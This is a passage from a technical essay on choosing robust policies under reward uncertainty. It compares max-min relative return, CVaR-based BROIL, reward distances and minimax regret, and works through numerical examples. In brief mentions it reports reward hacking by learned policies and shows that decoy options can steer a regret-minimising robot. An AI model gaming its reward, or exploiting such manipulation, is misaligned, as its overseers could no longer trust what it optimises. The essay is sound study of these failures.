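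For example, Alice's training maps had no lava, and standardization still allows lava weights of −10, +10 and −10 million. With the training behaviour as the reference, a max-min robot would never enter lava or any other terrain missing from training.

In practice, Liu, Sun and Zheng leave these steps out of the worst-case return and report how often they happen. In the tomato task, the max-min policy spent about 0.001 per cent of its time on them, compared with 0.003 per cent for ORPO with the better discriminator and 0.025 per cent for ordinary ORPO. When these steps are counted, max-min has a better worst case than ORPO with the better discriminator only if the reward for an unfamiliar step can fall below about −13,500 standard deviations.

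The discriminator may also miss some unfamiliar steps. It detected none in the pandemic and glucose tasks, and the researchers suspect that it was not fully trained or could not detect rare events.

### Guessing the correlation

The designer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and say they kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. But a larger r makes the worst case milder for any policy that improves on the proxy. For example, the traffic policy trained at r = 0.3 has a worst-case return of −2,795 if the true correlation is 0.1 and −22 if it is 0.9.

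The published figures for the tomato task don't quite fit this rule. Training at r = 0.2 gave a worst-case return of −0.72, compared with −1.37 at the chosen value of 0.4. The chosen policy spent much less time on unfamiliar steps, so it would have the higher worst-case return if those steps could be worth less than about −300 standard deviations. It also had the highest true return, but a designer could not check that.

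A wrong guess can lead to a poor policy. The researchers report the true return for nine values of r in each of four environments (all but RLHF). In 23 of those 36 cases, the max-min policy did worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. In the traffic task, it did better only at r = 0.3 and 0.4, and in the pandemic and glucose tasks only at 0.7 and above.

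If someone can supply the true reward for a sample of steps, the designer can estimate r and plan for the low end of its confidence interval. For example, a sample correlation of 0.4 from 100 independent steps gives a 95 per cent interval of about 0.22 to 0.55. That interval would be good enough in the tomato task, where every value tested from 0.2 to 0.6 beat the reference policy, but not in the traffic task. The paper also suggests minimising the largest regret across values of r, but does not test it.

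### Unit-length weights

For linear rewards, a simpler convention is to rescale every weight vector to length 1. This doesn't need a reference policy, but it makes the scale of each hypothesis depend on the units of the features. It also leaves the offsets unchanged.

The earlier encoding has one feature for benefit (0, 6 or 9) and another that is 1 if the route crosses unfamiliar terrain. The weights are (1, 0) under "harmless" and (1, −19) under "harmful". The second vector has a length of about 19, so rescaling it to unit length shrinks the returns under "harmful" to 0, 0.32 and −0.53. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the shortcut then has the highest expected return (4.2, against 3.2 for the long path).

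Suppose an engineer records the crossing in metres, and the shortcut crosses 100 metres of unfamiliar terrain. The same preferences then require weights of (1, −0.19), whose length is already about 1, so the returns under "harmful" barely change. The long path has the highest expected return (5.9, against −0.4 for the shortcut). Maximin picks the long path in both cases, as it does at any scale in the original table. But when all the returns are positive, a change of units can switch maximin's choice too.

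The linear version of max-min avoids this problem by transforming the features first. If φ is the feature vector at each step, the method computes Q, the average of φφᵀ over the reference policy's steps, and multiplies the features by Q^(−1/2). A weight vector of length 1 then gives an average squared reward of 1 under the reference policy. Since the method also requires a mean reward of zero, the standard deviation is 1. The result no longer depends on the features' units, but it does depend on the reference policy. The features must also vary enough under that policy for Q to have an inverse. Q has no inverse if a feature, such as lava, is always zero in training.

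### The range of attainable returns

Another option is to score the worst available policy 0 and the best 1 under each hypothesis. In the original table, the long path then scores 0.67 if the terrain is harmless and 1 if it is harmful. The shortcut scores 1 and 0, so maximin picks the long path.

Scores under this convention depend on which policies are available. Suppose the robot could also drive in circles on the unfamiliar terrain, for a return of 0 if it is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful. This is never the best option, but adding it stretches the range under "harmful" from 16 to 1,006. The shortcut now scores 0.98 under "harmful", and its lowest score is higher than the long path's 0.67, so the robot takes the shortcut. A new map can have the same effect by changing the best or worst available route. The designer also has to solve two planning problems for each hypothesis, one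 to find the best policy and one to find the worst.

### Distances between reward functions

Researchers who compare learned rewards with true ones face a similar problem, because two reward functions can look very different and still rank all policies alike. Gleave and colleagues proposed a solution called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). EPIC first replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same however anyone shapes it:

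R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S, S′ and A are random states and actions drawn from distributions the researcher chooses. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the standard versions of the two rewards. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this last step ignores differences in scale and shift.

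The max-min set uses the same kind of distance. If we skip the first step and use the reference policy's steps as the distribution, every reward in the set is equally far from the proxy. At r = 0.4, that distance is 0.55.

The first step is needed because standardization does not remove potential-based shaping. Suppose the reference policy moves back and forth between two rooms and earns +1 or −1 at random on each trip, so its rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Shaping then adds 3 for every trip in one direction and subtracts 3 for every trip back (with a discount factor close to 1). No policy gains from this in the long run, but the standard deviation rises to 3.2. After standardization, the differences between policies under this hypothesis are less than a third of what they would be without shaping, although the optimal behaviour is unchanged.

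EPIC draws states independently, so it may need the reward for a move that is impossible in the environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward can be inaccurate on moves unlike those in its training data. Its alternative, DARD, uses a model of how the environment responds to actions.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a whole family of distances. Each one converts rewards to a standard form, divides by a measure of size and then compares the results. One of their standard forms uses a policy π:

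c(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V(s) is the expected return from following π from state s onwards. This is potential-based shaping with V as the potential, and it lowers every policy's return by exactly the return of π. The result is the relative return again, with π as the reference policy.

Skalse and colleagues allow many measures of size, including the range of attainable returns. They also use this range to put regret under different rewards on a common scale. They prove that each of these distances is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike, and that each bounds, above and below, the worst-case regret from optimizing one reward in place of the other. Any two of these distances agree up to constant factors.

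In experiments on 49,152 pairs of rewards, the choice of size measure still affected how well the distances correlated with regret. EPIC's correlation was 0.778, but it fell to 0.052 with a different way of measuring size and distance. The standard form based on V reached 0.856 with sums of squares for both measures and 0.873 with sums of absolute values. Estimating these distances from samples can also be unreliable. In a robot-arm task, two equivalent rewards had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the true distance was zero.

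These methods are for comparing rewards, not for choosing policies. A constant factor matters little when measuring a distance, but the maximin policy can change when one hypothesis's returns double and another's do not. Suppose one hypothesis gives a penalty of 10 to a single step out of 100 and nothing to the rest, while another gives +1 or −1 to every step. Dividing each reward function by its largest absolute value makes the penalty as large as one step's reward under the other hypothesis. Dividing by the square root of the sum of squares makes it 10 times as large, and dividing by the sum of absolute values makes it 100 times as large.

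## Tail averages and the scale of sampled rewards

Under maximin, one hypothesis can determine the whole plan if its reward scale makes its returns the lowest. CVaR also depends on each hypothesis's reward scale because it averages returns from different hypotheses, though averaging over a share of the worst cases makes it look less fragile.

Suppose a robot has drawn ten equally likely reward functions from its posterior and must choose between two policies. The table gives each policy's returns, then their average over the worst tenth of cases (CVaR at level 0.9).

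| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Samples 1 to 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Sample 9 | −2 | 1 |
| Sample 10 | 1 | −2 |
| Worst tenth | −2 | −2 |
| Worst tenth, sample 9 doubled | −4 | **−2** |
| Worst tenth, sample 10 doubled | **−2** | −4 |

Policies A and B tie at first. Doubling the rewards in sample 9 makes B the cautious choice, and doubling those in sample 10 makes A the cautious choice, although B is better under nine of the ten samples. Neither change affects which policy is better under any sample.

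Widening the tail makes the choice less sensitive to scale but doesn't remove the problem. A and B also tie over the worst fifth, and doubling either sample breaks the tie in the same way. Over the worst three tenths, B averages 2.67 and A averages 1.67, but A scores higher once the scale of sample 10 passes 2. A also scores higher on the plain average over all ten samples once that scale passes 9.

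Scale affects whether a sample is in the tail and how much it counts there. Scaling up a negative return pushes the sample further into the tail, while scaling up a positive one can push it out. A return's sign depends on the offset, so CVaR is sensitive to offsets too. For example, adding 3 to both returns under sample 10 raises B's worst tenth to 1 and leaves A's at −2.

The effect is smaller if the robot can randomize. With the original numbers, it does best in the worst tenth by following each policy half the time. Doubling sample 9 raises B's share to 5/9, and doubling sample 10 lowers it to 4/9. Changing the scale of one of these two samples can move B's share anywhere between a third and two-thirds.

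### Where a sample's scale comes from

Many methods learn rewards by watching a person, the demonstrator, and assume that the person chooses each option with probability proportional to

exp(β × return).

As in inverse reward design, β measures how reliable the person is. Only β times the reward affects the probabilities, so the data can't separate β from the scale of the reward. If someone takes one of two routes 90 per cent of the time, the gap between their returns is log(9)/β. The gap is 2.2 if β = 1 and 0.22 if β = 10. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) derives a general formula, with the same factor of 1/β, for how much better each action is than the average one.

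If the person takes the better route every time, a larger gap always fits the data better, so only the prior stops the estimate from growing without limit. The prior also determines the weight of any feature missing from the demonstrations, such as lava, which doesn't appear in Alice's training maps.

Assuming the same β everywhere doesn't give rewards a meaningful unit, because people can choose consistently even when the choice hardly matters. Suppose someone picks their favourite of two teas 99 per cent of the time and the safer of two unfamiliar medicines 70 per cent of the time. With the same β for both choices, the inferred reward gap between the teas is more than five times the gap between the medicines.

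*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem for an agent heading towards a goal. Assuming a larger reward at the goal raises the probability that the model assigns to the best actions, even though the task is no easier and the best policy is the same. The researcher has to readjust β to compensate, and the model includes no rule for setting β in a new task. The paper proposes a model of behaviour that depends on the relative advantages of actions and does not change when the reward is rescaled or shifted.

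They also say that adding a constant reward in every state causes this problem, but Skalse and Abate show that the constant cancels in the choice probabilities in a discounted task that never ends.

### Weights of length 1

Most researchers set the scale by convention. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) compares this to choosing between dollars and cents, and proposes writing all equivalent rewards in one standard form. Brown and colleagues rescale each sampled weight vector to length 1 and set β to 10. They explain that scaling a reward function does not affect the optimal policy.

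That reason holds for one reward function at a time, but CVaR compares returns across 2,000 of them, so the convention determines how much each sample can contribute to the tail.

Another convention makes the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) uses it when sampling rewards for Atari games. The two conventions give the same returns for a hypothesis that puts all its weight on one feature, but if a hypothesis weights four features equally, its returns are half as large under the second convention.

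That is enough to break the tie in the ten-sample example. Suppose the table uses vectors of length 1, sample 9 depends on a single feature, and sample 10 weights four features equally. Switching to the second convention halves the returns under sample 10, to 0.5 and −1. The worst tenth is still −2 for policy A but is now −1 for policy B, so the robot chooses B. (The other eight samples may shrink as well, but by no more than half if there are only four features, so they stay out of the tail.)

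### How BROIL balances caution and average return

Brown and colleagues' method, BROIL, takes its name from the title of their paper, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. It chooses the policy π that maximises

λ E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)].

R is a reward function drawn from the posterior, and ψ measures how well π does under it. At λ = 1 the robot cares only about the average, and at λ = 0 only about the tail. There are two choices of ψ:

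- Absolute return: ψ = J(π).
- Return relative to the demonstrator: ψ = J(π) − J(demonstrator), with both returns under the same reward function. The paper calls this "baseline regret".

The second measure removes offsets, much as the training-time reference does. Removing them matters only for the CVaR term, because offsets don't affect how policies rank on average.

A linear program can find the best policy, which may randomize. Its main variables are u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the robot takes action a in state s. A policy's return is the sum of u(s, a) times the reward, so it is linear in u. The program also has a cut-off σ and a shortfall zᵢ for each sampled reward function. With ψᵢ for the policy's score under sample i and pᵢ for that sample's probability, it maximises

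λ Σᵢ pᵢψᵢ + (1 − λ) [σ − Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ / (1 − α)]

subject to these constraints:

- zᵢ ≥ σ − ψᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample
- u(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action
- Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) u(s′, a′) for every state s, with the second sum over all s′ and a′

The last constraint requires the visits to each state s to equal the probability p₀(s) of starting there plus the discounted arrivals, which ensures that some policy could produce these visits. Dividing u(s, a) by the total for state s gives that policy's probability of taking action a in s.

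A laptop solved the program in about two minutes for a grid of 3,600 states. Maximising value at risk, the cut-off where the tail begins, is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

In their first experiment, Brown and colleagues consider when a factory should replace machine parts. They draw 2,000 reward functions from a prior over costs, with a small chance that leaving an old machine alone is very expensive. At λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. At λ = 0 and level 0.99, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in the two middle-aged groups. The hypotheses all express costs in the same unit, so scale is less of a concern here than it is for a robot that infers a person's preferences from demonstrations and has no such unit.

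### The ambiguous demonstration

The second experiment uses a small grid with white cells, red cells and an exit in the bottom right corner. The robot sees one demonstration, which stays on white cells and leads to the exit. The demonstration shows some preference for white over red, but not how much worse red is. It also doesn't cover the top right of the grid, where the quickest way out crosses red.

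Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples from the posterior and used level 0.95, so the tail contained the worst 100 samples. At λ = 0, the robot took a shortcut through the red cell on the far right with absolute return, but avoided red completely with relative return. As λ rose, the relative version became more willing to take shortcuts. At λ = 1, the two versions are the same and cut through red.

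It may seem odd that a planner concerned only with bad cases would enter the unfamiliar cell. The formulas explain it. Absolute return is w · μ(π), so its worst cases include rewards that make white cells expensive too. Under those rewards every extra step hurts, and the robot protects itself by getting out quickly. Relative return is

w · [μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)].

A large penalty for white cells now lowers the demonstrator's return as well, so much of it cancels. The penalty for red cells does not cancel at all, because the demonstrator never entered one.

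A small example without discounting shows both effects. Suppose the shortcut crosses two white cells and one red, the long way crosses five white cells, and the demonstrator, who started farther away, crossed six. Two reward functions remain, both of length 1. In one, red is slightly worse than white, with a reward of −0.6 for a white cell and −0.8 for a red cell. In the other, red is much worse, and the rewards are −0.28 and −0.96.

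| | Shortcut | Long way |
|---|---|---|
| Return if red is slightly worse | −2.00 | −3.00 |
| Return if red is much worse | −1.52 | −1.40 |
| Lowest return | **−2.00** | −3.00 |
| Relative return if red is slightly worse | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| Relative return if red is much worse | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Lowest relative return | 0.16 | **0.28** |

The first result depends on the unit-length convention. It is at least as natural to rescale both reward functions so that a white cell has reward −1. A red cell then has reward −1.33 under one function and −3.43 under the other. The lowest return becomes −5.43 for the shortcut and −5 for the long way, so the robot that uses absolute return also avoids red.

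Relative return also depends on the scales here, because both routes beat the demonstrator. If we divide the returns under "slightly worse" by five, the long way's lowest relative return falls to 0.12 and the robot takes the shortcut.

Brown and colleagues tried a range of β values and found very similar results, though they note that a large β makes the absolute version copy the demonstrator in one state where it otherwise would not. They kept the weights at length 1 throughout, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two versions would remain under a different normalization.

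They also compared BROIL with LPAL, an older method that applies maximin to relative return without using a posterior. In their version of LPAL, the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the worst-case relative return is minus the largest gap between the robot's count and the demonstrator's on any single feature. The robot avoided red, but it also tried to match the demonstrator's number of white cells, so it moved partly at random and did not always leave quickly. Both versions of BROIL did better across the posterior.

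### Larger problems

The linear program needs a list of states and a known model of how actions change them. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, remove both requirements. Their method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, estimates its return under every sampled reward function, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises

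Σᵢ pᵢ kᵢ Jᵢ(π),

where kᵢ is λ + (1 − λ)/(1 − α) for samples in the tail and λ for the rest. With λ = 0.8 and α = 0.95, a sample in the tail counts six times as much as one outside it. Doubling a sample's scale doubles its influence on each adjustment, on top of any effect on whether it is in the tail.

In one test, the reward for a pole-balancing cart is b times its position on the track, where b is equally likely to be −1, −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0 or 0.2. Five of these seven hypotheses reward moving left and differ only in scale. At level 0.95, the tail contains less probability than a single hypothesis, so CVaR is the same as maximin. The cautious policy is to stay in the middle, where the reward is zero for every b.

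But the middle has this property only because the researchers measure position from there. If they measured it from another point c, the reward would be b(x − c), where x is the original position, and the fully cautious cart would stay at c instead, assuming the pole stays up equally long in either place.

Three tests use posteriors learned from rankings of demonstrations that people or a program made. Javed and colleagues sample from these posteriors with Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Bayesian REX applies the Bradley–Terry model to whole trajectories, with β in the exponent, and can draw 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

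- **Collecting rubbish:** from three comparisons, a robot had to learn to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode, compared with 3.4 for the next best method, and spent the fewest steps in the border.
- **Reaching a target:** a robot arm had to reach a target, sometimes with an unfamiliar region in the way. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in the region, compared with 13.5 for a policy trained on the average of the same posterior, and slightly more time at the target.
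- **Boxing:** in the Atari game, PG-BROIL averaged 23.9 more hits given than taken. No other method averaged more than 1.7.

These results for the rubbish and boxing tasks use the best value of λ. The rubbish task used 20 sampled rewards, so the worst 5 per cent was a single sample and CVaR again amounted to maximin.

Requiring unit-length weights also links the weights of unrelated features. The arm's reward has one weight for the target and one for the unfamiliar region. A weight of −0.6 on the region leaves 0.8 for the target, and a weight of −0.96 leaves only 0.28. Hypotheses that penalize the region more therefore put less weight on the target, though the demonstrations contain no evidence for this relationship.

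Javed and colleagues also replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure. This is the formula that Hahami and colleagues use for ensembles, applied to returns, with 1/β replaced by α, which is now a positive number that sets the amount of caution. The results were similar, but Javed and colleagues set α to 0.001 for the cart and 1 for the rubbish robot.

The right α depends on the size of the returns. Multiplying every return under every hypothesis by 10 has the same effect on the entropic measure's choice as multiplying α by 10, but it doesn't change how CVaR ranks the policies. In the ten-sample example with sample 10 doubled, the entropic measure with α = 1 picks policy A. If we divide all the returns by 10, it picks B. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR as an alternative when extreme rewards make their formula unstable. CVaR would also avoid the dependence on a common scale, though it would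 still depend on each reward model's individual scale.

### Tests of scale

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether multiplying individual sampled rewards by different numbers changes the cautious policy, though two later papers come close.

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. They point out that a threshold in raw reward units has no clear meaning, because rescaling a reward leaves it equivalent. They therefore divide the robot's regret by that of a policy that acts at random:

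[B − J(π)] / [B − J(random)],

where B is the best return available under the sampled reward. The result is 0 for the best policy and 1 for the random one, whatever the offset and scale. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when a high quantile of this ratio over the posterior is low enough. In a 5 × 5 grid, the bounds were nearly always correct and came close to zero after five or six demonstrations.

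This ratio fixes the scale of the score, but the samples still come from unit-length weights and a chosen β. It also discards information about how much is at stake. If policies A and B are the only options in the ten-sample example and the random policy picks each with equal probability, the worse policy scores 2 under every sample. A and B then tie on the worst tenth, however we rescale the samples. On the worst fifth, A averages 2 and B averages 1, so B is preferred even if sample 10 represents a disaster.

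In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models in the same way and compared their scores on four sets of prompts. On a scale from 1 to 20, the average variance between models' scores for the same response was 4.2 to 5.6. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt removes any constant offset, and the average variance of that difference was 0.09 to 2.4. On reasoning prompts, the variance fell from 4.71 to 0.09, so nearly all the disagreement there was a shift that both responses shared.

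Banerjee and colleagues derive a penalty from the full covariance of the rewards, which records how errors in different scores move together. If d is the vector of changes in the responses' probabilities and Σ is the covariance matrix, the penalty is dᵀΣd. The changes for each prompt add up to zero, so an offset shared by all of a prompt's responses contributes nothing. A penalty that used only the variance of each raw score would include the offset's variance.

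However, the comparison can't isolate differences in scale. If two reward models score the same response higher, one by 1 point and the other by 2, the variance of the difference is 0.5. These models rank the responses the same way, but two models that ranked them differently could produce the same variance.

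## Regret as a comparison that needs no zero point

Relative return removes offsets, but the designer has to choose a reference policy, and a different choice can send the robot down a different route. Regret needs no such choice, because it compares each policy with the best one available under the same hypothesis. An offset raises both returns equally. If Bᵢ is the highest return under hypothesis i, adding b to every return gives a regret of

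(Bᵢ + b) − (Jᵢ(π) + b)
= Bᵢ − Jᵢ(π).

Potential-based shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount as long as the potential is zero wherever the task can end, so it also cancels out of regret.

A constant added at each step does not cancel when computing regret if policies can end the episode at different times. In the three-state task in *DERAIL*, with a time limit of ten steps and a reward of +1 per step, leaving on the first step earns 1 and staying earns 10, so leaving has a regret of 9. Subtracting 2 from every reward changes the returns to −1 and −10, so staying now has a regret of 9.

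### Minimax regret over a set of rewards

To define minimax regret, Regan and Boutilier describe a policy by f, which lists the expected discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The policy's return under a reward function r is therefore r · f.

1. The regret of f under one reward function is R(f, r) = max (r · g − r · f), where g ranges over all policies.
2. The maximum regret of f is the largest R(f, r) over all the feasible reward functions.
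3. Minimax regret is the smallest maximum regret that any policy f achieves.

If the chosen policy's maximum regret is 5, no other policy can beat it by more than 5 under any feasible reward function.

With a finite list of reward hypotheses, a robot can find each Bᵢ by ordinary planning and then solve one linear program. The problem is NP-hard for a continuous range of rewards, as Oh and Kim (2012) point out in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that it is also NP-hard for a finite list of hypotheses that differ in how the world responds to actions.

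Planners outside AI use regret for the same reason. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) considers how much electricity generation Britain should build without knowing whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. In some scenarios the hydrogen network would cost a great deal, however many power stations the planner builds. A rule that minimises the worst total cost would depend heavily on that figure, whereas it cancels out when calculating regret.

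The two rules have also been compared on random problems with two scenarios and three decisions, with every cost drawn from between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost leads to an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret leads to 0.329. The lowest possible figure is 0.325, which a planner gets by choosing the decision with the lowest average cost. Minimising regret comes close to this, but the costs all have the same range, so the test doesn't cover differences in scale.

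Regan and Boutilier found that minimising regret has a further advantage when a program can ask a person about the rewards. Their program asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given reward is at least 5, and concentrated on the rewards that most affected its current policy or that policy's strongest rival. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it reduced the maximum regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average, while about two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. In a problem about sharing computing resources between servers, it asked about 12 per cent of the rewards, compared with 68 per cent when the same way of choosing questions was paired with maximin. A program that minimises regret can stop once it has identified the best policy, even if the returns remain uncertain.

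### Regrets in the three-policy example

The table shows the regrets for the robot that can stay put, take the long path or take the shortcut. The last two rows are for modified versions of the problem, explained below.

| | Stay put | Long path | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret if harmless | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Regret if harmful | 6 | 0 | 16 |
| Largest regret | 9 | **3** | 16 |
| Largest regret, "harmless" multiplied by 6 | 54 | 18 | **16** |
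| Largest regret, with a fourth option | 30 | 24 | **21** |

The long path has the smaller worst-case regret, whatever the offsets. Calculating regret subtracts 9 from every return under "harmless" and 6 from every return under "harmful", which affects maximin in the same way as adding 3 to every return under "harmful". If a robot can randomize and uses maximin after adding c to every return under "harmful", it takes the shortcut with probability c/19. Minimizing the largest regret is equivalent to setting c = 3, so a robot that does this takes the shortcut with probability 3/19, whatever offsets the designer used.

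Comparisons of largest regret still depend on scale. If we multiply every return under "harmless" by a, the long path's largest regret becomes 3a, while the shortcut's stays at 16. The shortcut's is therefore smaller once a exceeds 16/3, or about 5.3. With equal odds, the shortcut's expected return also becomes higher at that point. This is because the long path has regret only under "harmless" and the shortcut only under "harmful", so each path's largest regret is twice its average.

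When the hypotheses disagree about which policy is best, every policy has some regret under at least one of them, and rescaling that hypothesis's reward changes the regret. Relative return avoids this scale dependence if the robot can match the reference return under every hypothesis.

### Options the robot never takes

Now suppose the robot could also race across the terrain at full speed, which is worth 30 if the terrain is harmless and −100 if it is harmful. The robot won't do this, because its regret would be 106 if the terrain is harmful. But the new option raises the best return on harmless terrain from 9 to 30, which adds 21 to every other policy's regret in that case. The largest regrets of the other policies are now 30, 24 and 21, so the robot takes the shortcut, which has the smallest.

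The new option works like an offset. It increases the difference between the best returns under the two hypotheses from 3 to 24, and the choice switches when that difference passes 16, as it did with a constant added directly to "harmful".

Anyone who controls the menu can do whatever an arbitrary offset could. To make the robot choose a policy π₀, they can pick a number K at least as large as π₀'s largest regret and add one decoy option for each hypothesis i. The decoy is worth Jᵢ(π₀) + K under hypothesis i and has a terrible value under the others. The regret of π₀ is then K under every hypothesis, so another policy can have a smaller largest regret only if it beats π₀ under every hypothesis. The decoys can therefore select any policy that no other policy beats under every hypothesis. These are exactly the policies that offsets can select.

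Randomizing makes the effect gradual. Suppose the fourth option is worth 10 if harmless and −1,000 if harmful. The robot never uses it, but adding it raises the probability of taking the shortcut from 3/19 to 4/19.

In an example from *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2012), a delivery robot can carry on or check its goods first. Adding an option with twice the gains and losses of carrying on makes the largest expected regret 10,000 for carrying on and 14,999 for checking, so the robot no longer prefers to check. Anderson and Zachary worry about planners using regret to choose between projects from competing firms, because people can game the decision.

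Comparing policies two at a time can also lead in a circle. Suppose three policies have these returns under three hypotheses:

| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If only X and Y are available, X's largest regret is 1 and Y's is 2, so X wins. Y beats Z and Z beats X by the same margin. When all three are available, each has a largest regret of 2, so they tie.

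Adding an option to the menu usually doesn't change the other policies' regrets. Unless the new option is strictly better than all the others under some hypothesis, every Bᵢ (the best value attainable under hypothesis i) stays the same. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) calls this property "independence of never strictly optimal alternatives" and uses it as an axiom for a version of minimax regret.

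The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to this remaining dependence in 1954, arguing that an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) replies that an axiom matters only through its effect on people's welfare, and that violating Chernoff's does not lead minimax regret to a dominated choice, meaning one that some alternative matches or beats in every case. This defence is fairly weak for the robot, because the shortcut isn't dominated either, and taking it loses 16 if the terrain is harmful.

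### Dividing regret by the range

Dividing regret by the gap between the best and worst returns under the same hypothesis removes its dependence on scale. The result is 1 minus the score that runs from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, so minimizing its worst case selects the same policy as maximin on that score. In the original table, that policy is the long path, at any scale and with any offsets.

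But now the worst available option matters as well as the best. Adding an option to drive in circles on the terrain, worth 0 if the terrain is harmless and −1,000 if it is harmful, again makes the robot switch to the shortcut. Ordinary regret doesn't change, because driving in circles is never the best option.

A less extreme option is enough, as long as its return is below −42 under "harmful" and between 0 and 9 when the terrain is harmless. In most real environments, a robot has many ways to do terrible damage, and under this rule each of them can make smaller damage count for less.

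Anderson and Zachary mention another variant, which compares each decision with the average of all available decisions. It removes offsets but not scale, and it has the same weakness. It picks the long path in the original table but switches to the shortcut when driving in circles is added as an option.

### Regret and relative return

Relative return subtracts the same policy's return under every hypothesis, while regret may subtract a different policy's return under each. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where the two differ. An expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. The bottom route is worth 90 under both.

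| | Top route | Bottom route |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest return | 70 | **90** |
| Lowest return relative to the expert | **0** | −10 |
| Largest regret | 20 | **10** |

Huang and colleagues favour maximin here because it guarantees a return of 90, but that guarantee depends on the zero point. If we subtract 30 from both returns under the first reward function, the top route is worth 70 under both reward functions, the bottom route's lowest return is 60, and maximin switches to the top route. The other two rows stay the same.

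Adding a third route changes regret instead. If the route is worth 130 under the first reward function and nothing under the second, the largest regrets are 30 for the top route, 40 for the bottom and 90 for the new one, so minimizing the largest regret selects the top. Measured against the expert, the top and bottom routes still score 0 and −10, but that stability requires someone to supply a reference worth comparing with. Regret needs no expert, but the robot has to know the best return it could get under each hypothesis.

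The two measures also differ when one hypothesis gives every policy the same return. Every regret under that hypothesis is zero, so it never affects the largest regret. Every relative return under it is also zero, so no policy's lowest relative return can be above zero. A robot using relative return then has no reason to prefer a policy that beats the reference under all the other hypotheses over one that merely matches it.

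### Training language models to minimise regret

In May 2026, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied regret to language models. They use a single reward model and ask how wrong its scores might be. For a prompt with n possible responses and learned scores r̂₁, …, r̂ₙ, the plausible scores s₁, …, sₙ are all those with

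Σᵢ |sᵢ − r̂ᵢ| ≤ δ,

where δ is a budget for the total error. (They begin with probability distributions over reward functions, but a policy's expected reward depends only on the average reward function, which brings the problem back to this set.)

Let πᵢ be the probability that the language model gives response i. An opponent who wants to lower its expected score spends the whole budget on marking down its most likely response. To create regret, the opponent instead marks up a high-scoring response that the model rarely gives. The two cautious rules are therefore:

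- Worst-case value: maximise Σᵢ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ maxᵢ πᵢ
- Worst-case regret: minimise δ + maxᵢ (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σᵢ πᵢr̂ᵢ

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret rule has what they call a water-filling solution. Each response except the top one gets probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ if it scores above a threshold t and zero otherwise, and the top response gets the rest. A larger budget lowers the threshold, so more responses receive some probability.

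Suppose four responses score 3, 2, 0 and 0, and the budget is 2. The threshold is 1.5, so the second response gets a probability of (2 − 1.5)/2, or 25 per cent. The table compares this with the worst-case value rule and with always giving the top-scoring response.

| | Probabilities | Expected score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top score only | 100%, 0, 0, 0 | **3** | 1 | 1 |
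| Worst-case value rule | 50%, 50%, 0, 0 | 2.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| Worst-case regret rule | 75%, 25%, 0, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | **0.75** |

With a budget of 10, the value rule gives each response 25 per cent, while the regret rule gives 42.5, 32.5, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent. As the budget grows further, the regret rule also approaches equal probabilities. A real language model that gave every possible string of text equal probability would produce gibberish, so the budget can't be very large.

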